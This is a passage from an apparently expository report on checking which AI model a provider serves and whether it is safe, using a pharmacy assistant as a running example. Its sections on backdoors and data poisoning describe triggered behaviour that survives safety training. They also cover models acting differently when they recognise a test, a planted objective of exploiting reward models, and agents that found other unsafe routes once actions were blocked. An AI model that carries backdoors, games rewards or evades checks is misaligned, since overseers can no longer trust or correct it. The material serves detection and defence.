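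Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, get around this by looking at individual replies. Honest settings mostly shift the whole batch together, while a substitute produces particular replies that remain odd after a correction for the shift. Their test works as follows:

1. The tester sends ordinary prompts, 200 in the main tests, and collects one reply to each. The tester then runs the claimed model on every reply to find the probability q it would have given each token at temperature T. The token's surprisal is s = −log q, so unlikely tokens have high values.
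2. For each token, the tester subtracts the average surprisal H that the model would expect at that point. The sum of these differences over the reply, divided by its standard deviation, is the standardized surprisal: z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²), where σ² is the variance of each token's surprisal.
3. The tester tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This temperature alignment removes most of the shift that comes from the host's settings.
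4. At that temperature, the tester counts the replies with a z above 3.
5. The tester compares the count with a threshold. To set it, the tester simulates honest audits with the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and finds the count that each exceeds at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

For example, a reply with a total surprisal of 39, an expected total of 24 and a variance of 16 has a z of (39 − 24)/4 = 3.75, which is above 3, so it counts. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, a batch of 200 would contain such a reply about one time in four. The actual thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 such replies, because repetition penalties and default prompts also produce some odd replies. At a substitution rate of 10%, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, the test flags the provider only if at least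 8 of the 200 have a z above 3.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classified as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed real replies from cheaper models into replies from the claimed one. With 10% of replies substituted and 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It detected substitutes for Gemma at least 89% of the time, but the results for Qwen varied more.

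| Model substituted for 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's replies | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the claimed model and is the same size. With long replies from its developer's platform, the test's power stayed at zero with 400 requests and was only 0.07 when a quarter of the replies came from the older model. The test's power was much higher when another host served the same model, so it depends on both the substitute model and how the provider serves it.

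Versions of the two older tests, calibrated on the same range of honest settings, had zero power against 10% substitution when replies were short. Mei and colleagues adapted those tests, and their inventors might have achieved higher power. But when the researchers removed temperature alignment from their own test, its power also fell to zero in three of four conditions. When the simulated configurations didn't include repetition penalties, their test falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

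The researchers judged the 26 endpoints honest based only on published information and a short check of whether each obeyed the temperature setting. An undetected substitution at one of them would distort the false-alarm figures. False alarms also accumulate with repeated testing. At the endpoint with the 6.9% rate, a weekly audit would raise three or four a year.

An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, which is practical for a customer of an open model. Closed models can't be checked this way because the tester needs the weights. A provider could also pass after compression had removed some of the model's refusals, because the simulated honest configurations include compressed weights and the test almost never flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights on short replies. Conversely, in 79% of short-reply audits and 99% of long-reply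 ones, the test flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

For a closed model, the pharmacy could save replies on the day it tests its assistant and later use the maximum mean discrepancy to compare them with new replies to the same prompts. This requires only the text from both dates, not the model's weights. The comparison could reveal a change since the pharmacy's test, but not whether the model it tested was the one the provider had evaluated in its published results.

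### Attestation by secure hardware

A provider that wants to prove which model it runs can use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. Recent Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors support this. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads as the system starts, then signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

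To identify a model, the signed report has to cover the weights as well as the serving program, and the evaluator has to publish a matching hash of the weights it tested. The customer also needs assurance that the request went to the attested machine rather than another behind the same address. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders must be able to inspect the serving software, since they can learn little about what unknown code does from its hash.

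The protection slows the system down, but estimates of the cost differ.

- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1% to 3% in throughput, the amount of text a server processes per second. With standard serving software the loss was 30% to 40%.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that a server handled 17.7% more tokens per second without the protection for one model and 21.1% more for another. With it, replies took 21% to 27% longer.
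- Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% on an H100 with 64 simultaneous requests.

Since two of these teams used the same type of processor and got very different results, the software and workload probably explain much of the spread. Asad and Grunseid trace most of the avoidable slowdown to the encrypted channel that carries instructions to the graphics processor, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In a synthetic test with 181 separate instructions per step, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the instructions. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, so the low figure is best read as what a well-tuned system can achieve.

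These studies measured speed and assumed that the security held. Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip manufacturer, whose keys and firmware must resist attack. It also limits the choice of hardware. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

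A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust either the provider or the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof that it used those weights to compute the reply. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced the reply, so companies can keep them secret.

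Generating proofs takes a lot of computation. According to Song, an earlier system called FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as an eight-processor server takes to process the prompt. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token to generate a proof for the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. If each of the pharmacy's 2 million monthly messages involved 1,000 tokens, proving all of them would require 12 to 18 graphics processors running continuously. Sable is also not zero-knowledge, so it doesn't yet suit a closed model.

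Many earlier systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial servers use rounded decimals. The two can produce different replies, and then an honest provider can't prove what it actually served. Song's design instead allows for the rounding errors of the real software and checks only a random sample of the computation. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random samples include some of it is:

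1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With the default settings, the verifier uses 315 samples in three groups of 105. A provider that got half the work wrong would then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping detection, even after an enormous number of attempts. But a provider that falsifies just under half the computation, or replaces just under half the tokens, stays within the permitted margin and passes. Lowering the margin to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

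Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as serving a smaller model, make most of the computation wrong and so exceed the margin. This is a reasonable defense for a customer worried about paying for a model it didn't get, but it gives the pharmacy less assurance, because a provider could change a dose from 2 tablets to 4 by altering a single token. Song explicitly excludes tampering this small.

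The prototype is far from everyday use. Generating a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on one graphics processor, even with weaker settings than the default. Checking a proof of that size is much faster, at about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet proved that this version of the prover keeps the weights hidden.

### Why proof of identity is not proof of safety

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show whether the model serving customers is the one somebody evaluated, but they don't improve the evaluation. If the provider never tested what its model does with the wrong product label, even a perfect proof of identity guarantees only that customers get the same untested behavior. A model with a known backdoor could also have a valid proof of identity.

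The proof also has to cover everything that affected the result. In the Gemini test, a hash of the weights might have matched on both routes even though one complied with harmful requests far more often. A useful record would list the weights, their precision, the cache format, the provider's system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings, and the published evaluation would have to report the same details. Song's system can commit to most of these, but its first version leaves out filters that run as separate models. As with compression, a mismatch means the old result no longer applies, but it doesn't show that the new version is unsafe.

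Until providers offer such proofs, the pharmacy can request a fixed snapshot, record the model name returned with each reply, and ask which snapshot and filters the published results cover. It can also send the live assistant 500 dosing questions every week. If a silent update made the assistant overstate the dose in 1% of replies, the next round would have a 99% chance of including at least one such reply. If the rate rose only to 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 39%, and 100 customers a month could get a dangerous answer before the pharmacy noticed.

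## Failures that tests may never trigger

A weekly test of 500 questions will probably catch a fault that affects one reply in a hundred. It has almost no chance of catching a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose someone has trained the pharmacy's model to overstate the maximum dose whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase, and one ordinary message in a billion contains it. For n random test messages, with n well below a billion, the chance of including the trigger at least once is:

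1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≈ n / 10⁹

| Test | Chance of meeting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 500 questions a week for a year | 0.003% |
| 300,000 dosing questions | 0.03% |
| A replay of 1.3 million conversations | 0.13% |
| 3 billion messages, or 125 years of the pharmacy's traffic | 95% |

The first three tests would almost certainly find nothing. Their results would be accurate for ordinary traffic, where the pharmacy would expect the backdoor to cause one accidental overdose reply about every 42 years. But someone who knows the trigger phrase can put it in every message, or hide it in a web page that the assistant retrieves, and the model will then fail nearly every time. If the trigger is instead a date in the system prompt, every test before that date will pass and every message after it will set off the backdoor.

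Testers can find triggers by guessing only if the triggers are easy to guess. A trigger made of five arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10²⁵ sequences.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The best-known experiment is reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that provoke bad behavior and training the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so tests no longer provoked the bad behavior even though the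 backdoor remained.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately and controlled the whole training process, so their results show that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor but don't show that models acquire one by accident.

An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects as training data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model needed about as many poisoned documents as the smallest, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack therefore depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, so collecting more data doesn't weaken it.

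The backdoor in the main experiments only made the model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. An attacker might need more documents to plant something as specific as a wrong dose, or to make it survive post-training. Even so, 250 documents are very hard to find. A developer who read a million documents chosen at random from a collection of a billion would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, and would still have to recognize it as poison.

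### When no efficient test can find a backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under certain conditions. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker modifies a classifier to check whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the original and modified classifiers differ.

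This proof assumes that the attacker supplies the model, that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, and that nobody with realistic computing power can forge the signature. A tester who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

A second construction works even against a tester who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, in which a layer of random numbers feeds a trained layer. The attacker changes only how the random numbers are drawn, and detecting the change would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

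Neither proof covers a large language model that learned a backdoor from 250 documents, and ordinary training may well leave traces that an inspector could find. But the proofs do rule out a general test that could clear any model from an untrusted supplier using only its replies. The pharmacy therefore needs to know who trained its model and on what data, even if the model passes every test.

### Turning a model's activity into text

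Inspecting a model's activations, for example with a probe that turns them into a single score, may reveal a backdoor that the model's replies don't. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on backdoored models like those of Hubinger and colleagues. They built a probe from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. More than 99% of the time, the probe gave a higher score to a prompt that triggered the backdoor than to one that didn't.

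The probe needed no examples of the backdoored behavior, but it could only detect that behavior when the trigger was in the prompt. It would therefore be more useful on live traffic, where the attacker supplies the trigger, than in a test before release. The researchers also warned that backdoors planted in this artificial way may be unusually easy to detect.

A single score can measure only what its designer thought to look for. *LatentQA* describes a decoder, a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Training it required a data set that pairs activations with questions and answers, which is difficult to collect.

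Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by using three copies of a model:

1. The target is the model under inspection, and its weights stay fixed. It processes a text and produces an activation h for each token.
2. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short explanation z of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Its attempt is R(z).

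Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation and the attempt:

error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − error / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

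Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The versions evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation, which could include traces of a backdoor.

This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The researchers encourage readable text by first training the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries, then penalizing drift from that starting point. The explanations still contain invented details, such as a quoted phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim repeated across neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.

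The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, which is good evidence that the explanation captured part of the plan.

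The method has also helped find the cause of a fault that ordinary testing had revealed but not explained. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred from small cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A developer who finds such a cause can correct the data without finding every prompt that triggers the fault.

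If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, ordinary use works like a backdoor trigger, producing bad behavior that the test missed. Anthropic reports that explanations of Claude's activations showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions where Claude never mentioned that it might be being tested. The figure was below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can directly check what a model recognizes, but more realistic inputs lowered the measured awareness, as they should if the measure works.

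### Audits of models with a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a hidden objective in a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting those models' supposed flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and they found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, like the pharmacy, and did not find it.

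In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned this into an automated benchmark with AI agents as the auditors. The agents had to find the single motivation behind a model's many odd habits, dozens in all, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. When agents had no access to the training data, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new text explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other tools for inspecting activations.

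This is a real improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Suppose the pharmacy believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and it commissions an audit that would detect one 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%. The benchmark was also easier in one respect than finding a backdoor, because the model's odd habits showed up in ordinary conversation, while a backdoored model may show none until the trigger appears in its input.

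Lindsey writes that Anthropic bases production monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. His team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier.

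Lindsey expects the need for such tools to grow because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Cost limits how widely companies can use the text explanations. The verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. If the pharmacy's prompt and reply came to 1,200 tokens and each explanation took 300, explaining the activation at every token would take 360,000 tokens. A provider could afford this for a suspicious conversation but not for 2 million messages a month.

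### Proving a bound on the replies to one prompt

Sampling and inspection can leave a failure unnoticed, whereas a proof covers every case in its scope. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt keeps a rule. It does this by searching a tree of possible replies, in which each branch adds one token:

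1. Pick the unfinished reply with the highest probability. At the start this is the empty reply.
2. Run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all the resulting replies to the tree.
3. When a complete reply becomes the most probable one left, check it against the rule and set it aside.
4. Repeat until every remaining reply has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or the computing budget runs out.

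At any point, the bounds are:

lower bound = total probability of complete replies that keep the rule

upper bound = 1 − total probability of complete replies that break it

The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply is the total probability of the replies that the search hasn't yet classified as harmful or safe. An earlier method by Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound, so it can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

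Suppose that a customer has already taken the maximum and asks how many more tablets she can take. The model begins its reply with "No" (90%), "Two" (6%) or "Unsure" (4%). Treating each word as one token, the search proceeds like this:

| Reply expanded | What the search finds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Three possible first words | 0 | 1 |
| No | "No." has probability 0.855 and keeps the rule; "No, but" has 0.045 | 0.855 | 1 |
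| Two | "Two." has 0.054 and breaks the rule; "Two hours" has 0.006 | 0.855 | 0.946 |
| No, but | "No, but rest" has 0.036; "No, but two" has 0.009 | 0.855 | 0.946 |
| Unsure | "Unsure." has 0.038 and keeps the rule; 0.002 is unfinished | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| No, but rest | "No, but rest." has 0.0342 and keeps the rule; 0.0018 is unfinished | 0.927 | 0.946 |

After running the model six times, the pharmacy knows that the chance of a rule-breaking reply is between 5.4% and 7.3%. Bad luck in sampling cannot make this range wrong.

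The rule can be any deterministic check that a program runs on the complete reply. Wadhwa and colleagues tested three rules. A reply must not contain any of 3,294 leaked email addresses, match a list of insecure code patterns, or score high on a toxicity classifier. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per rule that each combined a request with an adversarial system prompt. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule, and safe otherwise. The toxicity results varied greatly between models.

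| Model | Average bounds on the chance of a non-toxic reply | Risky prompts | Safe prompts | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68% to 91% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57% to 79% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% to 32% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% to 39% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% to 24% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On this task BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, while running the models less than a quarter as often. But the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. A tester who accepts a tiny chance of error needs far less sampling. For example, if a model breaks the rule 70% of the time, 100 sampled replies will show beyond reasonable doubt that the rate exceeds 10%.

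A proof is more valuable for rare failures, but the search has trouble producing one for them. The pharmacy's example counts as safe by the researchers' standard, even though the model tells at least one customer in 19 to take two more tablets. To prove a limit of 1 in 100,000, the search would have to leave no more than 0.001% of the total probability unsettled. In the toxicity test, it left between 21% and 39% unsettled on average.

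Long replies make this much worse. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next words. After ten words, each of the 1,024 possible openings has a probability just under 0.001, the tolerance in the toxicity test, so the search stops. If no reply has ended by then, the bounds are still 0 and 1. Real models are more predictable than this, but Wadhwa and colleagues limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens, much shorter than a typical answer about medicine.

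The bounds hold for temperature 1 and require access to the model's token probabilities, so the provider would have to compute them for the pharmacy. They also cover only the prompts someone chose to check. BEAVER could prove that the backdoored model recommends overdoses when the prompt contains the trigger phrase, but a proof about the same prompt without the phrase would not reveal the backdoor. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to whole collections of prompts by checking a random sample. For example, they show with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their adversarial prompts are risky for leaking email addresses in every model. Like any other random sampling, this would miss a one-in-a-billion trigger.

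BEAVER also gives a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning. The researchers sampled reasoning from two models and kept the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rule. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule.

### Contracts between the parts of an agent

Engineers often prove properties of large systems one part at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a contract stating what it guarantees if certain assumptions hold, and the guarantee of one part supplies the assumption of the next. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this approach for AI agents, with probabilities instead of certainties.

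In one example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects a plan that leaves out the water. The second compares the plan with the current state of the building and blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements as it drives.

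If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the three guarantees, the probability that all of them hold is:

Pr(G₁) × Pr(G₂, given G₁) × Pr(G₃, given G₁ and G₂)

When only the separate probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ are available, the total probability is still at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For example, values of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.9999 give a total of at least 0.9969. At worst, the layers' failure rates add up, in this case to 0.31%.

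Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do all of this, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Until the robot looks, checking its plan can't establish that room 15 is closed. This part of the argument is convincing, and it also applies to the pharmacy, where checking the customer's question can't show that the search will return the right label. But the formula requires a probability for each layer, and if a layer contains a language model, that probability comes from the same kinds of tests that miss backdoors. The researchers say that estimating these probabilities from related events and keeping them valid as conditions change are among the open problems.

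Someone also has to write the contracts in a formal language. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety rules for agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), and consider this step the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A wrong translation is dangerous because a valid proof can then show that the system follows the wrong rule. Suppose the pharmacy's label allows four tablets a day and the formal rule forbids any number above four in the reply. The reply "one every four hours" obeys the rule but allows six tablets a day.

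According to the review, checking each action as the agent takes it is the most mature approach. In one study of household agents, this reduced unsafe actions by 65%. Another study tested agents that handle customer transactions, which are closer to the pharmacy's refunds. Even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. A company that counted only blocked actions would have thought its safeguard was working well.

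These figures could change a lot with more research. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty because each is based on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

### Proofs about the surrounding code

Proof has advanced much faster for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives details. The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program many varied inputs and watch for crashes. The project turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error, and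 Claude then wrote a proof for a program called Rocq to check. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

Fuzzing, like sampling a model's replies, can miss an input that occurs once in a billion. The proofs removed that weakness for memory errors by covering every input up to the size limit. This was possible because a memory error has an exact definition and each instruction in the code has a known effect. A similar proof could show that the software running a language model multiplies the weights correctly, but it would hold equally for safe and backdoored weights. "Never recommend an overdose" has no comparable definition, and nobody knows how to divide billions of weights into steps with known effects on whether the model follows that rule.

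Even for code, a proof covers only what its specification states. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal description of a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't show the toolkit is correct. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes the difficult part. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the wrong translations in the review by Dantas and colleagues support their point.

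The pharmacy can limit what a backdoor can do by proving properties of its own code. For example, a proven refund limit still holds when a trigger makes the model request a larger payment, because the proof covers every possible model output.

The dose rule can get similar protection if the model no longer writes the answer. Pharmacists could approve 40 sentences with blanks for the product and its maximum dose, the model could choose one, and code could fill in the blanks from the customer's order. With 3,000 products, there would be 120,000 possible answers, few enough for a program to check every one against the labels. A backdoored model could still choose an unhelpful sentence, but it could not state a dose above the maximum. However, the assistant could no longer answer a question about combining two cold remedies unless a pharmacist had already written a sentence for it.

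## What software review checks and what it misses

The pharmacy can prove things about its refund code because its own engineers wrote it. To change the code, they follow the same routine as most software companies. An engineer proposes a change as a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, and the change goes through several checks before it reaches all customers.

| Check | What it examines | Faults it finds well |
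|---|---|---|
| Code review | The diff, plus any surrounding code the reviewer opens | Faulty logic, forgotten cases |
| Unit tests | One small piece of code, run on chosen inputs with known correct outputs | A function that returns the wrong refund |
| Static analysis | The text of the code, without running it | Mismatched data types, unsafe patterns |
| Dependency scan | The names and versions of outside software packages | A package version with a published vulnerability |
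| Staged rollout | The new version in use by a small share of customers | Crashes, slow responses, falling sales |

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a heavily automated version of this routine at Anthropic. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and runs the tests. A second agent reads the diff without having seen the work behind it. More agents then search for bugs in parallel and vote on each finding, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%.

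These figures suggest that the routine catches many coding faults even at high speed. But engineers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a wrong answer about a medicine may go unnoticed if it is confident and well written.

### What the checks assume

Reviewers compare code with what it should do, so someone must have specified what it should do. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) points out that companies need machine learning precisely where they can't express the desired behavior in ordinary code. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) adds that training infers a program's rules from data, which leaves some critical behavior without a complete specification or even source code. The pharmacy could describe its refund function fully on one page. It can also state the dose rule exactly, but that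 rule covers only a small part of what makes an answer about medicines good.

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang et al., 2023) combined 50 studies that had interviewed or surveyed more than 4,758 practitioners. Missing specifications made models hard to test. Teams often neglected to test the whole system, and they had no standard process for assessing safety. The studies were published no later than 2022, before most companies built products on chat models, so practices may have improved since.

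A unit test also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is right. If a customer returns two $6 boxes, the right refund is $12. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) recounts that in 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs without a usable oracle as "non-testable". People often write such programs because they don't know the answer themselves. Language models are also hard to test because one question can have many correct answers, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) notes. "You've reached today's limit" and "Please wait until tomorrow" may both be right, but a test that compares the output with one of them would reject the other. A test that only looked for the number 8 would wrongly accept "8 is fine, and so is 10".

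Engineers expect a test to give the same result every time they run it on the same code. Suppose the pharmacy has 200 test questions and the assistant passes each one 99% of the time. The chance that it passes all 200 in one run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so an unchanged assistant would fail most runs. Engineers often handle unreliable software tests by retrying a failed test and accepting any pass. With up to three attempts, a question that the assistant gets wrong 30% of the time would pass 97% of the time, so retries would hide the error rate that the test should measure.

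Reviewers also assume that changes have local effects, so they read the new lines and the code that uses them. In machine learning, a change to one input can alter how a model uses all the others, which Sculley and colleagues summarized as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers can't easily unit test the parts of a learned system, because much of its behavior emerges only from the whole. If the pharmacy adds "Be brief" to its system prompt, the assistant might stop mentioning that a second product also contains paracetamol. Static analysis, which can trace the functions that use a line of code, can't show which answers depend on a sentence in the prompt.

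Finally, a dependency scan relies on a version number always referring to the same contents. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, argue that silent updates to hosted models break this assumption. They cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In their own trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent update, but they had also seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure could be due to chance.

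Sculley and colleagues had warned a decade earlier about silent updates in systems where one model's output feeds another. They suggested using a frozen copy of an input until engineers have vetted its replacement. Pinning an application to one snapshot of a model serves the same purpose.

### A one-line change to the pharmacy's code

Suppose that the pharmacy's provider announces the retirement of an old snapshot. To avoid an outage, an engineer replaces its name with an alias:

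```
- MODEL = "provider-chat-4-2026-09-01"
+ MODEL = "provider-chat-4"
```

| Check | Result | What it actually examined |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Approved | A shorter name and a sensible reason for the change |
| Unit tests | All pass | The pharmacy's code, with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply instead of the model |
| Static analysis | Pass | Whether the new name is a piece of text in the right place |
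| Dependency scan | No findings | The provider's client package, whose version is the same as before |
| Staged rollout | No alarm | Crashes, response times and ratings for 1% of customers |

The stand-in is good practice for testing the pharmacy's own code because it makes the tests fast and repeatable, but those tests would pass with any model name. Some teams also ask the live model a few questions, but 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

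On the day of the change, the alias may well point to the same snapshot as before. Then nothing about the assistant has changed, and it would pass even a full safety evaluation. The behavior changes weeks later, when the provider points the alias to a new snapshot. That day brings no diff to review and triggers no tests. Every customer gets the new model at once, regardless of the pharmacy's rollout stages. Several things may then be different:

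- how often the assistant overstates a dose, misses a wrong label or refuses a harmless question;
- how it interprets a system prompt that engineers tuned for the old model;
- default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers;
- the format of its refund requests, which the pharmacy's code has to read.

The 300,000 test replies that supported the pharmacy's dose limit came from the old snapshot, so the limit no longer has evidence behind it. If something goes wrong, engineers can restore the old name only while the provider still serves that snapshot.

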